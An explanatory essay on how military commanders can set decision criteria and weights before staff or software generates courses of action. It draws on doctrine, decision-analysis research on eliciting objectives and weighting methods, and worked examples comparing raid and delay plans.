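# Eliciting commanders' decision criteria and weights before options are generated

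## How commanders compare plans, and what it means to set criteria first

Military commanders mostly choose between plans that other people have written. In a battalion or larger unit, a staff of officers studies the mission and drafts one or more plans, called courses of action (COAs) or options, for the commander. Staffs compare options using evaluation criteria, such as lower casualties or a longer delay of the enemy, and give the criteria weights when some matter more than others. A commander can set the criteria and weights before anyone drafts an option or while looking at the options. In the second case, the commander may already like one of the plans, and that preference may shape the criteria.

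### Where doctrine puts the criteria

The U.S. Army's planning procedure, the military decision-making process, has seven steps. A headquarters first receives an order from the level above. In the second step, mission analysis, the staff works out which tasks the order implies, what forces and time the unit has, what restrictions apply and what the enemy will probably do. Around the time of the briefing that ends this step, the commander issues a commander's intent, typically three to five sentences on the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, along with more concrete planning guidance. The staff develops courses of action only after this. It war-games each one by playing it through against the enemy's expected moves, then compares the results, often in a table called a decision matrix. The commander approves one option, perhaps with changes, and the staff turns it into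 an order.

The criteria belong in the second step. According to the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a handbook for staff officers, drafting them during mission analysis or in the planning guidance "helps to eliminate a source of bias" before anyone analyses or compares the options. The bias is presumably that an officer who chooses criteria after spending two days building a plan will think first of those on which that plan does well.

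In Army doctrine, the chief of staff, the executive officer or the lead planner usually proposes the criteria, with weights if the staff needs them, based on the commander's guidance. The commander then adjusts both and approves them at the mission analysis briefing, where they are item 17 of 19 in the suggested outline. How much the criteria reflect the commander's own thinking therefore depends on how closely the commander reads the staff's draft.

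A commander may weight the criteria with a plan already in mind, before the staff has drawn one up. Commanders issue planning guidance at about the same time as the criteria, and in it they can name particular courses of action for the staff to review and rule out others. Setting criteria for comparison also applies only when the staff develops more than one option. A commander short of time can order a single option, which the U.S. Army handbook describes as the biggest time-saver.

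The handbook predates the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), which took over the planning chapters of an earlier field manual, so its wording reflects doctrine as of 2020. Thirty years ago, staffs set criteria much later in planning. Davis (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making*, a thesis at the Army's staff college, described a procedure in which infantry battalion staffs chose criteria and weights only at the comparison stage, after they had developed and war-gamed the options. Davis found no agreement in the doctrine and literature of the time on how to select or use criteria. He also called the matrix and its criteria the means by which the staff "justifies a recommended COA to the commander", which suggests that the recommendation could come before the criteria. In his view, a commander always decides on some set of criteria, "whether stated or not". Setting criteria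 earlier changes when people state them, but it is harder to tell whether it also changes the criteria they privately use.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) says the commander should establish selection criteria in the planning guidance, before the staff develops any options of its own. Once the planners have some tentative options, they brief them to the commander, who may drop options, add options or change the criteria. NATO calls it critical that planners review the criteria with the commander at that point. From then on, planners should apply the same criteria and weights to every option. The commander chooses the method of comparison, which can be free text, words such as good or bad, numerical ratings or a rank order. This doctrine concentrates on the operational level, which covers whole campaigns. Land units up to corps size follow a separate NATO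 procedure, according to the CIMIC-COE's *Tactical Planning Process*, a handbook chapter on civil-military cooperation.

In the U.S. Marine Corps, the commander specifies the criteria after the staff has developed its courses of action and just before the war game, according to the Marine Corps University's course page *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*. The Marine Corps Association's planning chart, *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, likewise lists the commander's evaluation criteria among the results of developing options. A commander who already prefers one of the plans can therefore let that preference shape the criteria.

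### From an objective to a score

An objective is something the commander wants to achieve or avoid, such as keeping friendly losses low. A criterion is a measurable standard that shows how well an option meets an objective, such as the number of soldiers lost. According to the U.S. Army handbook, a well-made criterion has five parts: a short title, a definition, a unit of measure, a benchmark that marks the desired value, and a formula stating which direction is better. In the handbook's example, "mass", counting the tanks that attack at the decisive point makes a good criterion, but counting platoons does not, because nobody can tell which platoons, where, or when. The commander in the Marine course names tempo, risk, logistic supportability, political considerations, the enemy's centres of gravity and friendly casualties. Most of these are headings that still need a definition and a unit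 to meet the handbook's standard.

A criterion's range is the span from its worst level to its best. Its weight measures how much moving across that range matters compared with moving across the ranges of the other criteria. Once the ranges and weights are set, a planner can use an additive value model, which multiplies an option's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the results.

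A staff does its calculations in a table called a decision matrix, and the common Army version uses a cruder method. Army Chemical Review explains that the staff ranks the options on each criterion, with 1 for the best, then multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds the products. The option with the lowest total wins. The two methods can favor different options. The example below takes its three criteria from the Army handbook, for a unit trying to delay an enemy advance; the two plans, the ranges and the weights are invented.

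| Criterion (worst to best level) | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own casualties (200 to 100) | 4 | 120: rank 1, score 0.8 | 130: rank 2, score 0.7 |
| Hours until the enemy reaches a set line (2 to 12) | 2 | 4: rank 2, score 0.2 | 6: rank 1, score 0.4 |
| Changes to how units are grouped (10 to 0) | 1 | 9: rank 2, score 0.1 | 5: rank 1, score 0.5 |
| Weighted ranks, lowest wins | | **10** | 11 |
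| Weighted scores, highest wins | | 3.7 | **4.1** |

With the same facts and weights, Plan A wins on ranks and Plan B wins on scores. In the additive model, Plan B loses 0.4 points for its ten extra casualties, but gains 0.4 for two more hours of delay and another 0.4 for four fewer regroupings. Ranking ignores the size of these differences, so a plan drops one place whether it has ten more casualties or a hundred more.

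Ranks also have meaning only relative to the options being compared. Adding a third plan may change the ranks of the first two, even if those two plans stay the same. This makes ranking an option-set scale. A fixed scale, such as the 200-to-100 range for casualties, can be set before any plan exists. The Army's benchmarks are also a simple fixed scale. The handbook's sample criteria set them at 136 casualties, three hours and seven regroupings, and Plan B meets all three while Plan A misses the last. A commander who wants to set criteria first in any strong sense needs a fixed scale, because options can't be ranked until they exist.

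Weights are easy to get wrong even in the simple matrix. An example in Army Chemical Review (2016) compares two plans on two criteria, with the lower score winning. Plan A wins 4 to 5 when the more important criterion is doubled, but Plan B wins if the less important one is doubled by mistake. In April 2016 the U.S. Army revised *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), then its manual for staff work, partly to correct errors in how to weight evaluation criteria.

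Some officers distrust scoring plans against criteria. An article from NDU Press (2018) holds that making a decision is largely an art and that the commander's experience and judgement matter most. It recommends involving the commander deeply in every step of the estimate. That is a reason not to leave the choice to a table, but hardly a reason to avoid setting criteria early, since a commander so involved would have more say in them.

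### Keeney's two orders

Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, named the two ways of proceeding. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he writes that people usually identify alternatives first and only then look for objectives or criteria to evaluate them. He calls this alternative-focused thinking and considers it reactive and backward. He defines values as "principles for evaluating the desirability of any possible alternatives or consequences". Because alternatives matter only as means to achieve values, he argues that values should come first, an order he calls value-focused thinking. He does allow for going back and forth between values and alternatives, so NATO's second look at the criteria is compatible with his principle.

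Keeney's example is air pollution. People who devise alternative standards have usually concentrated on a readily available measure, parts per million of various pollutants. If they had asked the people affected what they cared about, they would have found health, visibility and jobs, and would have evaluated the standards differently.

Keeney's reasons for putting values first differ from the Army's. The Army wants early criteria so that a later comparison will be fair. Keeney expects some gain in evaluation too, but he sees the greatest benefits in creating better alternatives and finding better decisions to face. In the Army handbook, evaluation criteria are standards for measuring one option against another, while the commander's intent and the planning guidance shape the options. NATO's selection criteria are closer to Keeney's approach, since they guide both the development of options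 and the choice among them. The two reasons also need different evidence, because early criteria might make comparison more honest without producing a better plan, or might lead to a better plan but still be altered when the time comes to choose.

### The plan the commander wanted, plus two

Both reasons assume that the staff offers real alternatives. But in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired Army major, drew on his experience of teaching the planning process to write that choosing a course of action (COA) feels redundant to staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA (with two throwaways)". A directed COA is one the commander has told the staff to produce, and the throwaways bring the number up to the customary three. This is one instructor's impression, with no count of how often it happens, but it fits a process in which the commander may name favoured options in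 the planning guidance.

Where staffs behave as Brender describes and build two of their three plans to lose, it matters little when the criteria are set. Almost any sensible list will favor the third plan, so the matrix won't reflect a real comparison. Setting criteria early can stop people from changing them later to suit a favored plan, but it doesn't produce real alternatives. Brender still sees value in developing more than one plan, because a workable option that isn't chosen can become a branch plan for changed circumstances, or a deception plan that the enemy will believe because it was feasible.

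His own method starts from risks. During mission analysis, planners list the obstacles to the unit's goal, grade each by likelihood and severity, and sort them into risks to the mission and risks to the force. They then devise at least two general counters to each. For instance, artillery can suppress enemy air defences or a deception can divert them, and each counter leads to a different plan. After the war game, planners take two to four of the highest risks as criteria, always weight risks to the mission above risks to the force, and choose the plan that reduces the weighted total most.

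The first half of this approach is nearly value-focused thinking, since planners use a list of concerns to generate the options. The second half brings back the problem that early criteria are meant to prevent, because planners choose the final criteria from the longer list, and weight them, after they have watched the plans perform. Brender also tells planners to avoid anything they cannot quantify, such as public sentiment or enemy resolve. A commander whose real worry is political, like some of those the Marine course covers, would find that worry missing from the matrix.

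### When a machine supplies the options

Software has begun to take over part of the staff's work. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes experiments with COA-GPT, an AI-supported planning tool for soldiers and their leaders. An AI planning system, meaning software that generates, scores or ranks courses of action, could reduce the problem of throwaway options, because producing a third or a tenth option takes the staff almost no effort. Such a system also changes the position of a commander who has not yet set criteria.

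A human staff normally recommends a plan after hours or days of war-gaming, and the commander can follow the argument as it develops. Software can deliver the options and its recommendation together. A commander who starts thinking about criteria only then already knows which option the software recommends, and can justify agreeing with it by listing criteria on which it does well. Choosing or adjusting criteria, weights or scores to justify an option already favoured is post-hoc rationalization, and it leaves the same record as an independent judgement. The first question is therefore whether fixing criteria before the system runs limits this, or whether people who have fixed their criteria find other ways to reach the same answer.

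A second question is whether commanders can state useful priorities before options are generated. A staff officer who has worked for a commander for a year can fill the gaps in vague guidance and ask when in doubt. Software may turn the same guidance into finished plans within minutes, filling the gaps with default settings or guesses. But weights describe trade-offs, and before any plan exists a commander may not know which trade-offs the ground and the enemy will impose. Someone who has never had to choose between ten more casualties and two more hours may have no settled view of what the hours are worth.

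## Listing objectives before any option exists

Commanders can usually say that delay and casualties matter before they can say how much weight to give a two-hour delay. Decision analysts therefore ask for objectives first and weights later. In experiments, people leave out about half of the objectives they later call relevant, so the completeness of the list depends a lot on how the analyst asks.

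### The interview

Keeney's work for Seagate, a maker of disc drives, shows the usual order of steps. In the 1990s Seagate had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted one set of objectives for them all. Keeney spent about an hour with each of 12 executives (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, *Generating Objectives*, 2008). He asked them to talk about any hopes, plans or objectives they had for the new company and wrote down every statement that suggested an objective. He then asked about groups they had barely mentioned, such as customers, shareholders and themselves. Afterwards he sent each executive a list, with a diagram of which objectives served which others, and invited corrections.

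An analyst could take a commander through much the same steps before any plan exists. Suppose a battalion has orders to delay an enemy column east of a river while the rest of its brigade prepares to defend the west bank. The analyst asks what the commander wants to achieve or avoid, and writes down the answers without sorting or challenging them. The commander wants to delay the enemy for as long as possible, keep casualties low, hold the ridge above the road and save artillery ammunition.

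When the commander can't think of any more objectives, the analyst asks questions to prompt them. Asked about the worst outcome, the commander says the enemy could reach the bridge first and cut the battalion off on the wrong bank, so getting everyone back across goes on the list. Asked about constraints, the commander says division has forbidden anyone to blow the bridge. The objective behind that ban is to keep a crossing that a later counterattack can use. Asked who else has a stake, the commander names the brigade commander, who needs a battalion that can fight again the next day, and the mayor of the town on the road, who wants the residents out before the shelling starts.

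The analyst then asks why each item on the list matters. The ridge matters because it overlooks the road, so holding it slows the enemy and gives the brigade time to dig in. Gaining that time is the battalion's whole task, so the analyst stops asking there. Analysts call the time a fundamental objective, meaning an end in itself for the decision at hand. The ridge is a means objective, which matters only because it helps to achieve another. Ammunition and the withdrawal across the river are also means objectives, since both help to save soldiers and vehicles. Which objectives are fundamental depends on who is deciding. For the division commander, the brigade's time is only a means of holding the river.

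Bond and colleagues use only fundamental objectives to evaluate options, and use means objectives to think of new ones. "Keep the ridge" is a means objective that already specifies part of a plan. A commander who treats it as an end will mark down any plan that delays the enemy somewhere else.

Finally, the analyst checks for gaps and double counting. To find gaps, the analyst can imagine two plans that do equally well on every objective and ask whether the commander could still prefer one. If so, the list is missing an objective. Low casualties and a battalion fit to fight the next day overlap, because every lost soldier makes both worse. The analyst therefore narrows next-day fitness to working vehicles. That leaves five objectives: more hours for the brigade, fewer soldiers lost, fewer civilians harmed, more vehicles in working order and an intact bridge.

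A means objective that stays on the list can decide a comparison. In the earlier example of two delaying plans, one criterion was the number of regroupings. Regrouping probably matters because it takes time and causes confusion, which already show up in the other two criteria as lost hours and lost soldiers. Plan B won by 4.1 to 3.7 with the regrouping criterion, but both plans score 3.6 without it. A staff that can't estimate how many hours or lives would be lost to regrouping could still defend keeping the criterion, but they should then leave those losses out of the other two.

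### How much people leave out

Bond and colleagues tested how complete the lists of objectives people write without help are. In three studies, they asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they had recently made or were about to make. The students then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked those that applied to them, and matched the ticked items to what they had written. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) repeated the exercise with doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic. The table gives averages per person.

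| Decision | People | Objectives ticked as relevant | Already on own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Dissertation topic | 20 | 21.9 | 9.6 | 12.3 |

The internship students were in the middle of interviewing for jobs, had a week to think, and received a reminder halfway through, but they did no better than the others.

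The students often left out objectives that mattered to them. A week after making their lists, the executive students ranked their ten most important objectives, and 35% of them had not listed the one they ranked first. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed. They gave only 2.9 to a planted objective that nobody had mentioned, which suggests that they weren't approving whatever they saw.

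At Seagate, Keeney merged the 12 executives' lists into 39 specific objectives, and the group agreed that these were what the company wanted. Each executive had named 14 of them on average, or 36%, even after Keeney's prompts and a chance to revise. That percentage depends on the size of the group, since each added person can lengthen the merged list, so it supports asking several people more than it shows that any one executive was forgetful. The obvious course for a headquarters is to have the commander, the operations officer and the logistics officer each write a list alone and then merge them. Bond and colleagues recommend that order for groups because discussion pulls people away from their own ideas towards the ones they hear.

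"About half" is a rough figure because the 2008 studies did not separate ends from means. The internship master list, for example, included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", which are nearly the same objective. Asking why each item matters would have shortened both the students' lists and the master list, and nobody knows what share of the fundamental objectives would still have been missing. The students also matched items generously, which understates the omissions. One counted "a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as the same thing as meeting senior managers. Bond and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

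### Prompts that work, and one that backfires

Bond and colleagues asked students why they had missed so many objectives in choosing a poster. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. The earlier data fit the first explanation, because people tended to list several objectives of one kind and almost none of another. In one study they named 2.6 objectives in their best-covered category and 0.6 in their worst, compared with 1.8 and 1.4 had the objectives been spread evenly. A commander who starts with the enemy could likewise list four objectives about the enemy and none about the town.

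To find out what helps, the researchers had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship. They averaged 6.4. Each student then received one of six requests to extend the list:

| Request | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Warning that most people miss over half, then add any | 2.77 |
| The warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| The warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
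| The warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| The warning, then add any under four category headings | 3.56 |

Four out of five students who were simply asked for more objectives added none, and a commander who hears "anything else?" will probably say no too. Warning students that the objectives they had forgotten mattered just as much as those they had listed made a large difference, and a demanding target added more. Category headings did not reliably improve on the warning. Students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28), though the warning may have influenced those ratings. Bond and colleagues suggest asking people to roughly double their first list.

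Examples did not help in a separate experiment with 158 business students, some of whom received four sample objectives. Allowing for those four, their lists were not reliably longer than those of students without samples. They also later recognised more objectives on the master list that they had missed, 10.8 compared with 7.9. Memory researchers know this effect, in which seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might do less harm.

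The Army has the staff draft the criteria, and a commander who reads that draft before listing their own is in much the same position as the students with the samples. Bond and colleagues recommend that people write their own list first, then consult a template for anything they missed.

### Do objectives lead to better options?

Keeney's larger claim was that stating values first produces better alternatives. León (1999), in *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking*, had two groups structure the objectives for the same decision problem. One group defined objectives and then possible solutions, while the other began with solutions. The group that started with objectives covered more aspects of the problem. According to Selart and Johansen (2011), in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, that group also came up with more solutions and more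 varied ones.

Selart and Johansen found only part of the same gain in a workplace. They gave 65 human resources employees of a large Swedish organisation 40 minutes to think of ways to save about £1,500 in the coming year. Half of them also received a list of goals, such as balancing the budget and keeping staff motivated. The employees with goals produced about 12 ideas each, while those without produced 16 to 19. Raters who didn't know which group an idea came from judged the ideas from employees with goals more innovative, at 4.38 on a five-point scale against 3.42.

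The result supports Keeney less than it appears to. The employees worked from goals they had not written, which is closer to the position of a staff with a commander's guidance than to that of the commander. Innovative ideas also weren't always useful. The published examples from the group with goals include "increase planning" and "expand personnel health programmes", neither of which obviously saves £1,500. They do match the goals on the sheet, which mentioned motivation and a better creative climate. Stated objectives steer people towards options that serve those objectives, and an objective left off the list loses that influence.

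The way objectives are presented can also affect the options people generate. Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon (2003), in *Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition*, gave 120 undergraduates a workplace problem with two conflicting objectives. Students who saw the objectives one at a time, and looked for solutions after each, produced more solutions, a wider variety and more that served both objectives than students who saw both together or saw none. Seeing both together may have produced a higher proportion of good solutions. A commander could ask for the plan that gains the most time, then the plan that loses the fewest soldiers, and then a compromise. Each of the first two plans would at least be a real attempt to meet one objective, unlike the throwaway plans that Brender describes.

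In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) ran five studies of people facing important decisions of their own and found that using objectives helped them create more and better alternatives. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (2016) found that prompting people with objectives improved their alternatives whatever their experience, and that in some decisions it could substitute for experience. Part of the gain came from the number of objectives people considered while they worked, so an incomplete list probably loses some of the benefit. An earlier experiment by Butler and Scherer found that objectives helped experts more than novices. The two studies differ on who gains most, but neither suggests that an experienced commander has nothing to gain.

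### What options bring to mind

The main objection to listing objectives first is that people discover what they care about by looking at real options. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *CritLens*, which presents software that helps buyers draw criteria from product reviews. Their example is a procurement officer who reads that a printer's driver failed after a macOS update and only then realises that compatibility is a key requirement. They conclude that people cannot define criteria all at once and have to build them up as they go through the evidence.

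The experiments give less support than one might expect to the idea that options remind people of their objectives. Of the 295 internship students, 141 had already chosen a position, and they listed no more objectives than those still deciding (6.2 against 6.6). All the students in the business school studies had already made that choice, and they still missed half of their objectives. A remembered option may be a weaker reminder than one still under consideration. But in León's study, people who started from options they had just thought of covered fewer aspects of the problem than those who started from objectives.

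The printer example also combines two kinds of discovery, finding a new objective and learning a fact about an option. The officer presumably wanted a printer that worked with the team's computers all along, and a question about the worst outcome could have brought that out. The review only added a fact about one product. Similarly, a commander who learns that a plan sends tanks over a weak bridge has learned something about the plan but has no new objective. Other discoveries do add an objective. For example, a plan may route supplies past a refugee camp that nobody had mentioned, and no prompting would have elicited concern for people the commander didn't know were there. A commander needs a rule for adding objectives later in such cases.

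Prompts can remind commanders of many of their objectives, and options can help even if they aren't candidates. Keeney recommends using the pros and cons of specific alternatives as prompts. An analyst could show the commander a plan from last year's exercise, or a deliberately bad one, and ask what is wrong with it. This would remind the commander of objectives without giving them a favourite option. None of the experiments above tried this, but it seems the easiest way to meet the objection.

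### When a language model suggests the objectives

Language models can now list objectives for almost any decision in seconds. Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared such lists with those that decision analysts had published for six organisational and policy problems. They scored the models' lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties that Keeney asks of a good set. The individual objectives scored well, with medians of 5 or more on properties such as being measurable and understandable, but the sets scored badly, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. The models usually produced 20 ungrouped objectives, many of them means rather than ends, even when the prompt asked for fundamental objectives only. Keeney looked at two of the lists, for evacuating large buildings, and judged that "both lists are better than most individuals could create", but that neither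 was fit for a proper analysis.

All the scored lists came from GPT-4o Mini, a small model that newer ones have long overtaken, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model can write. Newer models may still write the most complete lists where the objectives are already public, however. GPT-4o Mini's most complete lists were for energy decisions in a defence department, where the analysts had taken their objectives from public documents that the model had probably seen too. For judging the performance of junior soldiers, the simple prompt gave a list without motivation, resilience or work ethic. No public document records what a particular commander wants from a particular battalion this week, so even a better model can't learn it from one. A procurement executive whom Wu and colleagues interviewed similarly complained that ChatGPT's reports on product reviews were "too generic"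 and lacked the details that mattered to the buyer.

Some designs leave the criteria and weights entirely to the model. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompts have the model read the question and the alternatives, write three to five criteria, weight them by comparing them in pairs, score the alternatives and choose one. This is what Keeney calls alternative-focused thinking, done by a model instead of a person. If a commander's system worked this way, the same model would set the criteria, after seeing the options, and make the recommendation.

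Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm first, so that the model's list doesn't anchor them, and merge the two lists afterwards. The model's framing can still replace the human one during the merge, as it does in their worked example on defence energy. The human list, invented for illustration, included "minimize dependence on foreign sources". The merged list uses the model's version, dependence on "vulnerable or adversary-controlled" sources, so relying on a safe ally no longer counts against an option. Domestic jobs and political friction, which were only on the human list, were also dropped in the merge. The analysts may have had good reasons, but a commander who skims the merged list could miss all three changes. It would be safer to keep the commander's wording wherever the lists agree and to have the commander approve every deletion.

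A model can also help without proposing objectives. The warning and the numerical target that worked on the internship students require no knowledge of the decision, and neither does asking why each item matters. Software could give a commander these prompts and leave the answers to the commander. It could then offer its own suggestions, which would serve as the master list that Bond and colleagues noted is rarely available for a real decision.

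Machines may help more by producing options once people have said what they want. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, interviewed stakeholders about their objectives for an energy transition, used the answers to guide an optimisation model, and ranked the resulting 691 alternatives by the stakeholders' preferences.

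## What a weight means and what is needed to set it in advance

A list of objectives is enough to reject a plan that does worse than another on every objective, but not to choose between a plan that saves aircraft and one that saves missiles. To make that choice, the commander has to say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. A weight expresses this tradeoff only if it comes with the range of outcomes being considered on each objective.

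### The additive formula

The additive value model gives each option a single score:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here a is an option, n is the number of criteria, v₁(a) is the option's score on the first criterion, from 0 to 1, and w₁ is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) describes a weight as a scaling factor. In practice it works like an exchange rate, setting how many missiles the commander would expend to save one aircraft.

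The simplest way to score a criterion is along a straight line, so that losing one aircraft instead of none lowers the score as much as losing eight instead of seven. If the commander values these losses differently, an analyst can ask for a midpoint, the level where going from the worst level to it is worth as much as going from it to the best. If the commander puts the midpoint between zero and eight losses at three, each of the first three losses counts for more on average than each of the last five, and the analyst draws a curve through the three points.

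Adding up the scores also assumes that the value of a step on one criterion doesn't depend on how the plan does on the others. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) lists this among the conditions for using the model. The assumption fails if the missiles are air-launched, because forty missiles in store are worth little to a unit that has lost the aircraft to fire them. An analyst who finds such a link should redefine the criteria before asking for weights.

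### What "twice as much" can mean

Suppose an air commander is planning a raid on a defended airfield. Ground-launched missiles can knock out air defences before the aircraft arrive, so plans that use more missiles lose fewer aircraft. The commander says aircraft losses matter twice as much as missiles, and the staff write down weights of 2/3 for aircraft lost and 1/3 for missiles used.

The staff then score three invented plans in two ways. The first uses ranges of 0 to 8 aircraft lost and 10 to 50 missiles, which the commander set before anyone drew up a plan. The second takes its ranges from the plans themselves, so losing two aircraft counts as the worst possible result.

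| Option | Aircraft lost | Missiles spent | Score on fixed ranges | Score on ranges from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 0.67 | **0.67** |
| B | 1 | 18 | **0.85** | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

On the fixed ranges, B scores 7/8 for aircraft and 32/40 for missiles, so its total is 2/3 × 0.875 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.85. On the ranges taken from the plans, one lost aircraft covers half the aircraft scale, and B's total drops to 0.60. The best plan is B on the fixed ranges and A on the ranges taken from the plans, although the weights are the same in both columns.

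The difference comes from the exchange rate between aircraft and missiles, which the commander never stated. On the fixed ranges, eight aircraft share a weight of 2/3, so each is worth 1/12 of a point. Forty missiles share 1/3, so each is worth 1/120, and one aircraft equals 10 missiles. When the aircraft range shrinks to two, those two share the same 2/3, so one aircraft equals 40 missiles.

A staff officer could also read the sentence literally, to mean that one aircraft is worth two missiles. Plan A then uses the equivalent of 50 missiles, B 20 and C 14, so C is best. In general, C is the best plan if an aircraft is worth fewer than 8 missiles, B if it is worth between 8 and 32, and A if it is worth more. "Losses matter twice as much as missiles" is compatible with all three ranges.

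### How a hopeless plan changes the winner

Now someone adds a fourth plan, D, which loses eight aircraft and spends 50 missiles. Nobody would choose D, since A spends the same number of missiles and loses no aircraft. With fixed ranges, D scores zero and the other scores don't change. With ranges taken from the options, adding D widens the aircraft scale from two losses to eight. The value of one aircraft drops from 40 missiles to 10, and B's score rises from 0.60 to 0.85, which puts it ahead of A.

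D doesn't have to be hopeless to change the result. A plan that lost three aircraft and spent 50 missiles would be enough, because B would then score 0.71 against 0.67 for A. Whoever selects the options can therefore change the result without changing the weights. Staff officers who prefer B can leave a reckless plan in the comparison, and those who prefer A can remove it as infeasible before scoring. Both steps look like ordinary staff work. The throwaway plans that Brender describes may therefore do more than fill up the customary three options, because a bad enough plan sets the scale for the others. Software that drafts dozens of plans and discards the worst before scoring also changes the scale, whatever its designers intended.

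In the "relative value" technique in the U.S. Army staff handbook, planners score the worst plan on each criterion 0, the best 100, and the rest in proportion. They then add the scores, weighting them only if the commander wants. Without weights, the three raid plans total 100, 130 and 100, so B wins. The unweighted totals still imply an exchange rate, here 20 missiles per aircraft, which is set by the spread of the options.

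With only two plans, relative value gives 100 to one plan and 0 to the other on every criterion, however small the gap. The handbook warns that comparing plans by rank can make one gallon of fuel count as much as one casualty. Relative value does the same if two plans differ by one gallon and one casualty.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting avoids much of this trouble by asking about ranges directly. For the raid, with fixed ranges, it goes as follows.

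1. The analyst writes down the worst and best level of each criterion, here 8 and 0 aircraft lost, and 50 and 10 missiles spent.
2. The analyst describes an imaginary plan that is at its worst on everything. It loses eight aircraft and spends 50 missiles. If the commander could move just one criterion to its best level, which would it be? The commander picks aircraft, and that swing gets 100 points.
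3. The analyst asks how much the other swing is worth by comparison. The commander thinks that saving 40 missiles is worth half as much as saving eight aircraft, so it gets 50 points.
4. With more criteria, the commander goes on choosing the next most valuable swing and rating it against the first.
5. The analyst divides each number by the total, which gives 100/150 and 50/150, or 2/3 and 1/3.

Adding a criterion changes every weight but not the exchange rates already settled. If the commander also cares how long the airfield stays closed, and gives that swing 25 points, the weights become 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, but an aircraft is still worth 10 missiles.

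The analyst should then turn the weights back into a question the commander can answer from experience, such as "Would you spend ten more missiles to bring one more aircraft home?" If the commander says twenty would be fine, the weights were wrong and should be 0.8 and 0.2. B is still the best option in that case, because it wins anywhere between 8 and 32 missiles per aircraft. But 10 is close to the lower limit, and a commander who said 10 but meant 7 would want C.

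The trade-off method starts from this kind of question. The analyst offers two imaginary plans. One loses no aircraft and spends 50 missiles, and the other loses eight aircraft and spends 10. The commander prefers the first. The analyst then adds aircraft losses to that plan, one at a time, until the commander finds the two plans equally good. If that happens at four losses, then four aircraft are worth 40 missiles, and the weights are again 2/3 and 1/3.

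Riabacke and colleagues consider the trade-off method harder for the person answering, partly because checking for consistency means comparing many pairs. The method can also bias the weights. Sun and colleagues gave 336 people a hypothetical choice of apartment with three criteria, and the weights depended significantly on which criterion the comparisons used as a yardstick. They had expected this because they thought people would start from the worst level in each comparison and move too little from it. Using both the most and the least important criterion as yardsticks, and reconciling the answers, reduced the effect.

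Swing weights depend on their starting point too. The older SMART method begins with the least important criterion, at 10 points, and works up, whereas swing begins with the most important, at 100, and works down. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022), university students weighed criteria for choosing a mode of transport, and the two methods showed different degrees of bias towards the starting point. According to Sun and colleagues, an earlier experiment with known true weights found that both methods gave too little weight to the important criteria and too much to the minor ones. A commander's swing weights are therefore approximate even when the analyst asks every question correctly, which is a good reason to test how far a weight can move before a different plan ranks first.

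### Rating, ranking and comparing in pairs

Quicker methods require less of the commander. In direct rating, the commander gives each criterion a number from 0 to 100, and the analyst rescales the numbers so they add up to 1.

SMARTER, a later version of SMART, requires only a ranking of the criteria. With n criteria, the one ranked k-th gets a weight of (1/k + … + 1/n)/n, so two criteria always get 0.75 and 0.25, and three always get 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Riabacke and colleagues note that groups agree more easily on a ranking than on precise weights. But a commander cannot use a ranking to show that the first criterion matters far more than the second, and the second only slightly more than the third.

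In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), people compare criteria two at a time, so five criteria require ten comparisons. They answer with phrases such as "strongly more important", which the method converts to numbers. The conversion is the weak point because people mean different things by the same phrase.

The table shows the methods applied to the raid, using the fixed ranges. The answers are invented, but a commander might plausibly give any of them.

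| Method | Commander's answer | Weights (aircraft, missiles) | Missiles per aircraft | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Aircraft 90, missiles 60 | 0.60, 0.40 | 7.5 | C |
| Swing weighting | 100 points, 50 points | 0.67, 0.33 | 10 | B |
| SMARTER | Aircraft first | 0.75, 0.25 | 15 | B |
| AHP | Aircraft "strongly" more important | 0.83, 0.17 | 25 | B |
| AHP | Aircraft "very strongly" more important | 0.875, 0.125 | 35 | A |

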